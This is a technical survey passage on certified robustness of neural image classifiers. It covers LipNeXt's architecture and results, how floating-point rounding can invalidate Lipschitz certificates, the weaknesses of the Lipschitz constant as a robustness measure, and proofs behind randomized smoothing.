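Earlier Lipschitz networks were small, mostly with 32 million parameters or fewer, and larger versions soon stopped improving. Hu and colleagues designed LipNeXt to grow to billions of parameters. The network represents an image as a grid of positions, each with a list of numbers called channels. Each of its blocks does the following:

1. It adds a learned number to all channels at each position, so that the network can tell positions apart.
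2. It multiplies the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. It shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, a sixteenth in each of four directions, wrapping around at the edges.
4. It multiplies the channels by Rᵀ and then by a second orthogonal matrix, and adds a bias.
5. It takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. After the last block, the network computes the ℓ2 norm of each channel over all positions, which also has a constant of 1, and passes the results to the classification layer.

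The shifts take the place of convolutions, since they are the only step that moves information between positions. Without them, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel also lowered accuracy, to 79.0%, perhaps because the network then loses information about where things were.

Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. They state this as a general result, but it is true for filters that are small compared with the image and can fail for larger ones. For example, on an image three pixels wide, a filter with the entries ⅔, ⅔ and −⅓ in one row also preserves distances. This error does not affect LipNeXt's constant, because a shift only rearranges values and so preserves distances.

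The CIFAR-10 results below include several earlier designs. BRONet, from 2025, uses orthogonal convolutions computed with Fourier transforms. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns give certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255:

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
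| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, with generated images | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 256 million | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
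| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

At about the same size and without extra data, LipNeXt has higher certified accuracy than BRONet at every radius, by 3.4 points at the largest. AOL and SLL have higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt at that radius, but considerably lower ordinary accuracy. Making LipNeXt four times larger raised its ordinary accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting on a small dataset.

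Extra training images made a bigger difference than the architecture. Adding images generated by a diffusion model raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt by 6.0 points at the smallest radius and 11.6 at the largest. With the same kind of extra data, seven earlier methods of controlling the constant all scored between 76.4% and 78.3% at the smallest radius, so the choice among them matters little. But more data may not help indefinitely. Brau and colleagues cite a finding by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

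On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate models for radius 0.14 and radius 1. LiResNet is an earlier design that estimates its layer norms by power iteration and penalises their product. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy:

| Network | Parameters | Trained for radius 0.14 | Trained for radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
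| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At radius 0.14, the largest LipNeXt is 3.6 points ahead of BRONet in certified accuracy when neither uses generated images. It is only 0.5 points ahead of the BRONet that does use them, despite having 23 times as many parameters. The 8.2-point gain at radius 1 is over a network about 40 times smaller, so it does not separate the effect of the design from the effect of size.

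LipNeXt's design makes a billion-parameter model practical to train. On eight H100 processors, one pass through the training data took 8.9 minutes, compared with 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet. LipNeXt also continues to improve as it gets wider. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth stopped helping at about 64 blocks.

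### Certificates and rounding errors

The proofs behind these certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In float32, a common number format for neural networks, each operation can have a relative error of up to 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 parts in 100 million. Rounding can invalidate a certificate by distorting the certificate's calculation or by changing the network's output.

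Errors in calculating a certificate can be serious. Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and in doing so found flaws in the reference code of GloRo, an earlier method for training certifiable networks. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which GloRo's code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded on an even larger share. Tobler and colleagues' certifier avoids rounding by calculating with exact fractions.

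Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that this is not enough, because the network still rounds when it runs. Suppose a network adds 1,000,000 to a score and later subtracts it, which would leave the score unchanged in exact arithmetic. Float32 numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so a score of 0.031 becomes 0 and a score of 0.032 becomes 0.0625. Two scores on either side of the rounding threshold therefore end up 0.0625 apart, however close they were. This means the computed function is not Lipschitz, and no larger value of L can fix the certificate.

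A Lipschitz certificate usually underestimates the true distance to the boundary, and this margin can absorb some rounding error. Murray still found false certificates for all three networks that Tobler and colleagues had certified, for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, his search among ordinary images found none.

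The result changed when Murray assumed that an attacker controls the weights. He added a bias of 1,000,000 to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images. There may be more, since the search can miss some. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot detect the tampering, because biases do not affect the Lipschitz constant.

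Murray's solution keeps the constant L of the exact network and accounts for rounding separately. Let L be a Lipschitz bound for the lead of the predicted class over another class. The certifier approves an input x at radius ε if, for every other class,

computed lead at x − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ limits how far rounding can move the lead at x, and E₂ does the same for every input within ε of x. In the proof, the exact lead at x is at most E₁ below the computed lead. Moving to a nearby input in exact arithmetic lowers the lead by at most L·ε, and rounding at that input lowers it by at most another E₂.

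The certifier calculates these limits layer by layer. A layer can multiply the error it receives by slightly more than its spectral norm, and it adds new rounding errors in proportion to the length of its input. The certifier also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. It computes the spectral norms using Gram iteration with an allowance for rounding. This took 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with tens of hours using exact fractions.

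These limits assume the worst at every layer. Before a network is deployed, one can tighten them by also running it in the more precise float64 format and measuring how far the results differ. The table shows the certified accuracy, in percent, under each approach:

| Dataset | Radius | Assuming exact arithmetic | Worst-case rounding | Measured rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
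| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (62 characters) | 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

CIFAR-10 loses far more than the others. The EMNIST-ByClass network has the same architecture, so Murray attributes the difference to the task. CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times as long as the radius to be certified, compared with 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass, so rounding uses up a larger share of the margin. The new certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches and certified nothing at the standard radii for the tampered networks. A machine-checked proof covers the certifier's theory but not its program.

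Murray tested only fully connected ReLU networks, and his method certified nothing in the 16-bit format float16. It cannot handle a layer if the number of inputs times the largest relative rounding error is 1 or more. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format that Hu and colleagues use to train LipNeXt, a layer reaches that limit at 256 inputs. LipNeXt's layers have between 1,024 and 5,792, so Murray's method could not certify LipNeXt running in bfloat16. The widths would not be a problem in float32, but someone would first have to extend Murray's analysis to cover the rounding in LipNeXt's pooling step. Until then, LipNeXt's certified accuracies hold only for exact arithmetic.

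## What the constant shows and misses as a measure of robustness

Researchers generally expect a network with a smaller Lipschitz constant to be more robust, as *Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes. A smaller constant gives a larger certified radius if the margin and the norm stay the same, but two trained networks rarely have the same margins. In experiments, estimated constants separate ordinary networks from robustly trained ones fairly well, but they predict poorly which of two robustly trained networks is harder to fool.

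### Constants without margins

Rescaling the scores changes the constant but not the robustness, so comparing two constants is meaningless unless the margins are comparable too. The same problem arises in tracking the constant during training. *Pay attention to your loss* proves that the constant grows without limit if training drives the cross-entropy to zero. In its MNIST experiment, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found that the steepest slope at the training inputs of a small network grew 63-fold. Margins usually grow too, so this does not make the network 63 times as fragile. But rescaling may not explain all of the growth, because they saw a similar rise with squared error, which penalises scores that overshoot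 their targets.

### Steep regions away from the data

A classifier can be as robust as possible at its data points and still have no finite Lipschitz constant. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives an example with two training points of different classes. The score is constant on each side of the plane halfway between them and jumps at the plane. No perturbation shorter than half the distance between the points can change either prediction, and no classifier can do better for both. The jump makes the global constant infinite, but the local constant around each point is 0 up to the plane, so a local certificate gives the full radius.

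In trained networks, the steepest slope overall seems to be close to the steepest slope at the data. Khromov and Singh trained a network on three overlapping classes in a two-dimensional square, where they could sample a million points. The steepest slope in the square was about 144, compared with 136 at the training points and a product bound of 389. The slope was steepest near the decision boundary, which ran close to the training points. For this network, restricting the constant to the neighbourhood of the data would lower it very little.

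For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the product bound was about 10⁴⁰ times the steepest slope found at 200,000 ImageNet images. A certificate based on this bound would therefore be tiny whether or not the network is fragile. To look for steeper slopes in the smaller ResNet18, the researchers blended the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes into a million mixtures. The slopes at these mixtures were higher, but by less than a factor of two.

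This suggests that most of the gap comes from the bound being loose, as Tsuzuku and colleagues found for a much smaller network. But mixtures of images cover a tiny part of the input space, so there could be much steeper regions elsewhere. Fazlyab and colleagues list relying on global constants as a limitation of their training method, since it can make the certificates too conservative.

### Different norms and wrong predictions

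A ranking of classifiers by Lipschitz constant can reverse when the norm changes. For example, two linear classifiers for CIFAR-10 images might each have a margin of 1 at some input. The first classifier's margin depends on a single pixel value, with a weight of 2. The second's depends on all 3,072 values, with a weight of 1/√3,072 each. The first margin has the larger Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm (2 versus 1), but the second has the larger constant in the ℓ∞ norm (about 55 versus 2).

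| Classifier | ℓ2 constant | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ constant | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel value | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| All pixel values | 1 | 1 | 55 | 0.018 |

The second classifier is twice as robust in ℓ2, but the first is about 28 times as robust in ℓ∞. *Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* describes the ℓ∞ constant as the one typically of interest for images, but most 1-Lipschitz networks control the ℓ2 constant.

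A small constant can also mean that the network has learned very little. A classifier that gives every input the same scores has a constant of 0, and no perturbation can change its prediction, but it is useless. Khromov and Singh saw a milder form of this when training convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with some of the labels shuffled. The estimated constant first rose as more labels were shuffled, because the networks' outputs had to change more sharply between inputs to fit the noise. Once a network could no longer fit the noise, its constant fell. Such a network might have larger certificates, but most of the certified predictions would be wrong.

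### Estimated constants and accuracy under attack

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, compared estimated local constants with accuracy under attack for six kinds of training:

- natural training, with no defence;
- gradient regularisation (GR), which penalises steep gradients;
- locally linear regularisation (LLR), which penalises curvature in the loss around training images;
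- adversarial training (AT);
- robust self-training (RST), which mixes the ordinary loss with an adversarial one, weighted by λ;
- TRADES, which penalises differences between the outputs for an image and for a perturbed copy, weighted by β.

They attacked each test image with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the result back into the allowed region. They used ten steps and ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 on Restricted ImageNet, which covers a subset of the ImageNet classes.

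To estimate the local constant, they ran a similar ten-step search for the nearby image with the largest ratio of output change (in ℓ1) to input change (in ℓ∞), then averaged this ratio over the test images. The accuracies below are percentages:

| Training | CIFAR-10 constant | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack | Restricted ImageNet constant | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
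| Natural | 425.7 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 32,229 | 93.5 | 7.9 |
| GR | 28.5 | 80.7 | 21.3 | 887 | 88.5 | 62.1 |
| LLR | 94.7 | 91.4 | 22.1 | 4,796 | 93.4 | 52.6 |
| RST, λ = 0.5 | 20.7 | 85.1 | 39.6 | 452 | 92.0 | 79.2 |
| RST, λ = 1 | 23.2 | 84.6 | 40.9 | 355 | 92.1 | 79.7 |
| RST, λ = 2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 41.8 | 394 | 91.1 | 81.4 |
| AT | 26.2 | 83.5 | 43.5 | 288 | 90.3 | 82.3 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 85.0 | 43.7 | 2,145 | 92.3 | 79.9 |
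| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.4 | 85.6 | 46.6 | 397 | 90.8 | 82.3 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 84.5 | 48.6 | 201 | 88.9 | 82.1 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that networks with a small local constant mostly have high accuracy under attack. The rank correlation between the two is 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on Restricted ImageNet, where 1 would mean that the network with the smaller constant is always more accurate under attack. But much of this correlation comes from the difference between networks trained with robust methods and the rest. Among the seven networks trained with AT, RST or TRADES, the correlation drops to 0.11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on Restricted ImageNet.

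The constant can be a misleading measure of robustness. On CIFAR-10, GR and TRADES with β = 1 have almost the same constant, but TRADES has twice the accuracy under attack. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 has 2.4 times the constant of GR, yet its accuracy under attack is 18 percentage points higher. For RST on CIFAR-10, raising λ increases both the constant and the accuracy under attack.

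Lowering the constant too far can also reduce accuracy, both ordinary and under attack. On MNIST, raising β from 3 to 6 in a small network cut the constant from 7.8 to 2.9, but ordinary accuracy fell from 99.0% to 97.5% and accuracy under attack fell from 96.7% to 93.7%. In a larger network, the same change lowered the constant from 2.1 to 1.4 and slightly raised accuracy under attack, from 98.5% to 98.7%. The small network may have lacked the capacity to be both smooth and accurate.

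The correlation does not establish that a small constant causes robustness. TRADES directly penalises changes in the output, and AT trains against the kind of attack used in the test, so the training method may produce both the small constant and the robustness. The comparison also leaves out the margins. The estimate and the attack both follow gradients for ten steps, so gradient masking could make a network look smoother and more robust than it is. However, Yang and colleagues repeated the tests with a second attack and reached similar conclusions.

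### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

In these experiments, the robust methods lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94% to about 84%. Yang and colleagues argue that the data don't make this loss inevitable, because images of different classes are far apart. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, nearly seven times the size of the attack. The other datasets they checked are also well separated, apart from a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

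Suppose that any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Yang and colleagues construct a robust and accurate classifier as follows:

1. The score for a class is minus the distance to the nearest possible input of that class, divided by r. Each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r.
2. At an input from class A, the score for A is 0 and every other score is at most −2.
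3. A perturbation shorter than r changes each score by less than 1, so A still has the highest score.

This classifier makes no mistakes on inputs from the classes and is robust up to distance r. But computing its scores requires knowing every possible input of every class, so the proof shows only that such a classifier exists. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) uses a similar construction on the training images alone. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.58 away in ℓ2, which would allow a certified radius of about 2.3. Even the largest LipNeXt certifies only a little over half of the test images at radius 0.42. But Huster and colleagues concede that their function would probably do badly on new images.

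A robust classifier may also be impossible to learn from the available data, even if one exists. Prach and Lampert prove this for a family of artificial tasks in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024). Every task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a simple learning algorithm always finds a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy. Yet every learning algorithm has less than 51% robust accuracy when averaged over the tasks.

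In these tasks, the sign of one input number gives the label, but a small perturbation can flip that sign. The other numbers also determine the label, even after a small perturbation, but the rule connecting them to the label differs from task to task, and the training examples don't provide enough information to learn it. Separation between classes therefore does not guarantee that training can achieve both accuracy and robustness. Yang and colleagues found signs of a similar difficulty in real networks. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with AT had an accuracy under attack about 50 percentage points lower on test images than on training images.

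### What norm-bounded ReLU networks cannot represent

Huster and colleagues argued instead that Lipschitz methods were failing because the networks could not fit the data. They trained a ReLU network with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST and penalised its product bound. Stronger penalties enlarged the certified region at first, but then stopped helping and lowered ordinary accuracy. Adding layers helped little. The certificates were no better on the training images than on new ones, which suggested that overfitting was not the cause.

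They traced the problem to how often a ReLU network can change its slope without a large product bound. For a function of one variable, they add up all the changes in its slope from left to right, then add the absolute values of the slopes at the two ends. They call the total the intrinsic variability of the slope and prove that it is at most 2k for a network whose ℓ∞ product bound is k. The argument follows a straight line through the input space:

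1. On a line of unit speed in ℓ∞, each input coordinate has a constant slope of at most 1 in absolute value. Its total is at most 1 + 1 = 2.
2. A linear layer multiplies the largest total by at most the layer's ℓ∞ norm.
3. A ReLU never increases the total.

The slope of |x| changes by 2, from −1 to 1, and the end slopes add another 2. The total is 4, so the product bound is at least 2, although the Lipschitz constant is 1. For a zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine turns, the total is 9 × 2 + 2 = 20, so the product bound is at least 10. A network trained to keep its product bound below 10 therefore cannot use this zigzag at full slope, however well it would separate the classes.

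Huster and colleagues' argument that the limit carries over to ℓ2 relies on the false claim that a matrix's spectral norm is never larger than its ℓ∞ norm. A counterexample is the matrix with a single column (1, 1), which has a spectral norm of √2 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1. The later proof by Anil and colleagues does cover |x| in ℓ2.

This limitation comes from combining ReLU with the product bound, not from small Lipschitz constants. The GroupSort activation avoids it by sorting its inputs. To compute |x|, for example, a first layer can map x to (x, −x)/√2, which GroupSort sorts into (|x|, −|x|)/√2. A second layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 then returns |x|. Both layers have spectral norm 1, so the product bound is 1, which is the true Lipschitz constant of |x|.

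Brau and colleagues describe two general results of this kind. Anil and colleagues proved that norm-limited GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function arbitrarily closely without exceeding its Lipschitz constant, although their proof is for the ℓ∞ norm. Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can do the same. Both results apply only to single-output networks, and approximation theorems do not establish how large the network must be or whether training will find the right weights.

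### The role of the loss

A 1-Lipschitz network can in principle draw the same decision boundary as any ordinary network. *Pay attention to your loss* demonstrates this by training one to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. It blames the poor accuracy of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks partly on the default settings of the loss. For two classes, the cross-entropy is

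log(1 + e^(−τ · lead)),

where the lead is that of the correct class and τ, usually 1, is the inverse of Prach and Lampert's temperature t. Since a 1-Lipschitz network cannot scale up its scores freely, the choice of τ determines which images matter most during training:

| Change in the lead | Fall in the loss, τ = 1 | Fall in the loss, τ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| From −0.1 to 0.1, correcting a mistake | 0.10 | 10 |
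| From 1 to 1.5, enlarging a safe lead | 0.11 | almost 0 |

With τ = 1, enlarging the lead of an already safe image lowers the loss more than correcting a mistake, while with τ = 100 only correcting the mistake matters. *Pay attention to your loss* reports 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network trained with a tuned τ, or with a tuned required lead in the hinge loss.

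The tuning does not remove the trade-off. For a given architecture, the settings with higher ordinary accuracy gave lower accuracy at a fixed radius. As τ grows, training approaches that of an ordinary network, and the certified radii are small. As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average certified radius, counting the radius of a misclassified input as negative. *Pay attention to your loss* proves that a classifier with the best possible average can be wrong almost half the time on a two-class problem, even if the classes do not overlap. In practice, large certified radii come with lower accuracy. The limit on the constant does not reduce accuracy by itself, because rescaling the scores can satisfy that limit.

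### The law of robustness

Fitting noisy data with too few parameters forces the Lipschitz constant to be large. Bubeck and Sellke proved this in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). If a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions, its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

√(nd/p).

Here the constant is meaningful without a separate margin, because the model has to match numerical labels, which fixes the scale of its output. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

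- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with Lipschitz constant L rarely differs from its average by much more than L/√d. Points drawn evenly from a sphere of radius 1 have this property.
- The model fits the labels below the noise level, so its mean squared error on the training data is smaller than the variance of the noise. It must therefore have memorised some of the noise.
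- The model's output depends smoothly on its parameters.

A rough version of the proof shows where the formula comes from:

1. Take one function with constant L, chosen without seeing the labels. Its values on the data vary by only about L/√d, so the chance that it matches the noise in n labels is about e^(−nd/L²).
2. A model with p parameters can produce roughly e^p meaningfully different functions.
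3. For one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images with 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million. If we ignore constant factors and rescale the images to length 1, a model with 1.5 million parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of about 10. Lowering the constant to about 1 would take 154 million parameters, far more than the 50,000 or so that are typically enough to fit the labels.

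These numbers depend heavily on isoperimetry, and photographs may not satisfy it with d = 3,072, since neighbouring pixels are closely related. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) assumed only that the data are bounded, a much weaker condition, and obtained a lower bound of order √(n/p). For the model with 1.5 million parameters, that is only 0.18. They also proved a bound of order n^(1/d) for any function that fits the data, however many parameters it has. For CIFAR-10 this is about 1.004, and the bound is weak unless the number of examples is exponential in the dimension. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem is for squared error, but according to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues have since extended such laws to common classification losses.

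The law gives only a lower limit, so a large model can still have a large constant. Khromov and Singh found that extra parameters can lower the constant in practice. They trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100 without any Lipschitz penalty. The estimated constant rose until the networks were just large enough to fit the training data, then fell as width increased further. The test loss followed the same pattern, but they did not compare the constants with accuracy under attack, so it is unclear whether the wider networks were harder to fool.

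## The Lipschitz bound of a classifier averaged over Gaussian noise

Every Lipschitz bound so far depends on the network's weights or on how it was built. Averaging a classifier's outputs over Gaussian noise gives a bound that depends only on the amount of noise. This bound holds for any network, even one with no finite Lipschitz constant, but it applies to the averaged classifier, not the original.

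### The smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier into a smoothed classifier. For an input x, the smoothed classifier predicts the class that the base classifier is most likely to return after independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each number in x.

A hard base classifier returns one class, so its output for a given class is 0 or 1, and averaging counts votes. A soft one returns a probability for each class, and averaging takes the mean of these probabilities. If f is the base classifier's output for one class, the smoothed score for that class is, in both cases,

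f̂(x) = E[f(x + δ)],

where E is the average over the noise δ. This is an integral of f weighted by a Gaussian bell centred at x, in other words the convolution of f with a Gaussian. Salman and colleagues point out that mathematicians know it as the Weierstrass transform. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural network, so in practice one estimates it from random samples.

Two groups had proposed similar methods as heuristic defences before anyone proved a guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee using inequalities from differential privacy, and Li and colleagues then proved a stronger one. Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the class probabilities alone.

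The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. With σ = 0.5, it moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 28 in ℓ2, while the certified radii in the examples below are around 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that the noise drowns out the adversarial change.

### Why averaging removes jumps

Suppose x is a single number and f(x) is 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise. This step function has no finite Lipschitz constant. Its average over the noise is the probability that x + δ is at least 0. This equals Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. The averaged function is smooth, and its steepest slope, at x = 0, is 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ.

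The same happens to any function with values between 0 and 1. The noisy copies of two nearby inputs form clouds that overlap almost entirely, so the base classifier receives nearly the same mixture of inputs for both. Only the parts of the clouds that do not overlap can make the averages differ. For two inputs 0.1 apart and σ = 0.5, those parts contain 8% of each cloud, so the smoothed scores at the two inputs differ by at most 0.08 for any base classifier.

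The argument does not depend on what happens inside the network. It covers attention layers and the defence that rounds pixel values.

### Lemma 1: one constant for the averaged score

In an appendix to their paper, Salman and colleagues prove two Lipschitz bounds for noise of standard deviation 1 and any f with values between 0 and 1. Lemma 1 gives f̂ a constant of at most √(2/π), about 0.80. The proof has three steps:

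1. Write f̂(x) as an integral over all points t of f(t) times a Gaussian weight. Only the weight depends on x, so differentiating the integral never requires differentiating f. With X for the noise, the slope of f̂ in a direction u of length 1 is E[f(x + X) · (u · X)].
2. Since f is at most 1 in absolute value, this slope is at most the average of |u · X|.
3. In any direction and any number of dimensions, s = u · X is a standard Gaussian number. The average of |s| is √(2/π).

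The printed formula for the gradient has x − t where it should have t − x, but the absolute value in the second step makes the sign irrelevant.

The second step gives away a factor of 2. Since f is never negative, noise with a negative s can only reduce the slope. The slope is therefore largest when f is 1 wherever s is positive and 0 elsewhere, which leaves only the positive half of the integral:

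∫₀^∞ s · φ(s) ds = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40,

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. This is half the stated constant, and no smaller value works for every f, because the step function reaches it. The stated constant would be exact for functions with values between −1 and 1, such as the difference between two class scores.

Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) also get the smaller constant in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, but they attribute the improvement to an extra assumption that the base model is Lipschitz. The calculation above assumes only that f lies between 0 and 1.

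If the noise has standard deviation σ, both constants are divided by σ, because measuring distances in units of σ gives the case above.

### Lemma 2: a limit that depends on the score

The step function's average is steepest where it equals ½ and flattens toward 0 and 1. Every smoothed score must flatten near these extremes. If f̂(x) is 0.99, the base model returns a value close to 1 on almost all noisy copies, and a small shift in x can't bring in many copies with a low output.

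Lemma 2 makes this precise with the inverse normal function Φ⁻¹, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. Salman and colleagues prove that, for noise of standard deviation 1,

Φ⁻¹(f̂(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

For noise of standard deviation σ, the constant is at most 1/σ.

To prove this, write p for f̂(x). By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(f̂) is the slope of f̂ divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so it is enough to show that f̂ never has a slope above φ(Φ⁻¹(p)):

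1. As in Lemma 1, the slope in direction u is the average of f · s, where s is the noise in that direction. The average of f itself is fixed at p.
2. To make the average of f · s as large as possible, f should be 1 where s is largest and 0 elsewhere. Let h be the function that is 1 where s ≥ c and 0 where s < c, with c = −Φ⁻¹(p) so that h also has average p. The points where h is 1 form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a plane.
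3. Compare any other f with h. Where s ≥ c, h − f is at least 0, and where s < c, it is at most 0. The product (h − f)(s − c) is therefore never negative, and neither is its average. The term with c drops out because h and f have the same average, so the average of h · s is at least the average of f · s.
4. The average of h · s is the integral of s · φ(s) from c upward, which equals φ(c) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)).

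Salman and colleagues prove the third step by contradiction, moving weight from where f is greater than h to where it is less. This turns f into h, so the two versions of the proof are the same argument.

The inverse normal function is infinite at 0 and 1, but the smoothed score f̂ takes these values only if f is 0 almost everywhere or 1 almost everywhere, and in either case f̂ is constant.

For σ = 1, the steepest possible slope at each score is as follows:

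| Smoothed score p | Φ⁻¹(p) | Steepest slope by Lemma 2 | Sharper constant from Lemma 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.175 | 0.399 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.027 | 0.399 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 0.003 | 0.399 |

Lemma 2 also has a geometric interpretation when the base classifier is a half-space. If x lies a distance D inside the half-space, the smoothed score is Φ(D/σ), so σ · Φ⁻¹(f̂(x)) equals D, the signed distance from x to the boundary. For any other base classifier, σ · Φ⁻¹(f̂(x)) is still 1-Lipschitz, so it can serve as a score with a known Lipschitz constant.

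### From Lemma 2 to a certified radius

Let p_A be the smoothed score of the predicted class A, and p_B the highest smoothed score of any other class. Replacing each score p by Φ⁻¹(p) keeps the classes in the same order, so it doesn't change the prediction. Each transformed score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, so the formula margin/(2L), applied to the transformed scores, gives the certified radius

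R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Brau and colleagues derive it in the same way. Multiplying all scores by 10 does not change a radius, but applying Φ⁻¹ does, because it stretches the scores near 0 and 1, where they can change only slowly as the input changes.

With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Salman and colleagues first derive the radius for σ = 1, then say that the general formula follows from a version of Φ for standard deviation σ. The version they print lacks a factor of 1/σ, so its values would range up to σ instead of 1, but the radius they state is correct.

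The table compares the radii for σ = 0.5. In the first row with a clear winner, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, so the margin is 0.8. The stated constant is 0.80/0.5 = 1.60, which gives a radius of 0.8/(2 × 1.60) = 0.25. Lemma 2 gives a radius of 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

| p_A | p_B | Lemma 1, stated constant | Lemma 1, sharper constant | Lemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
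| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 1.55 |

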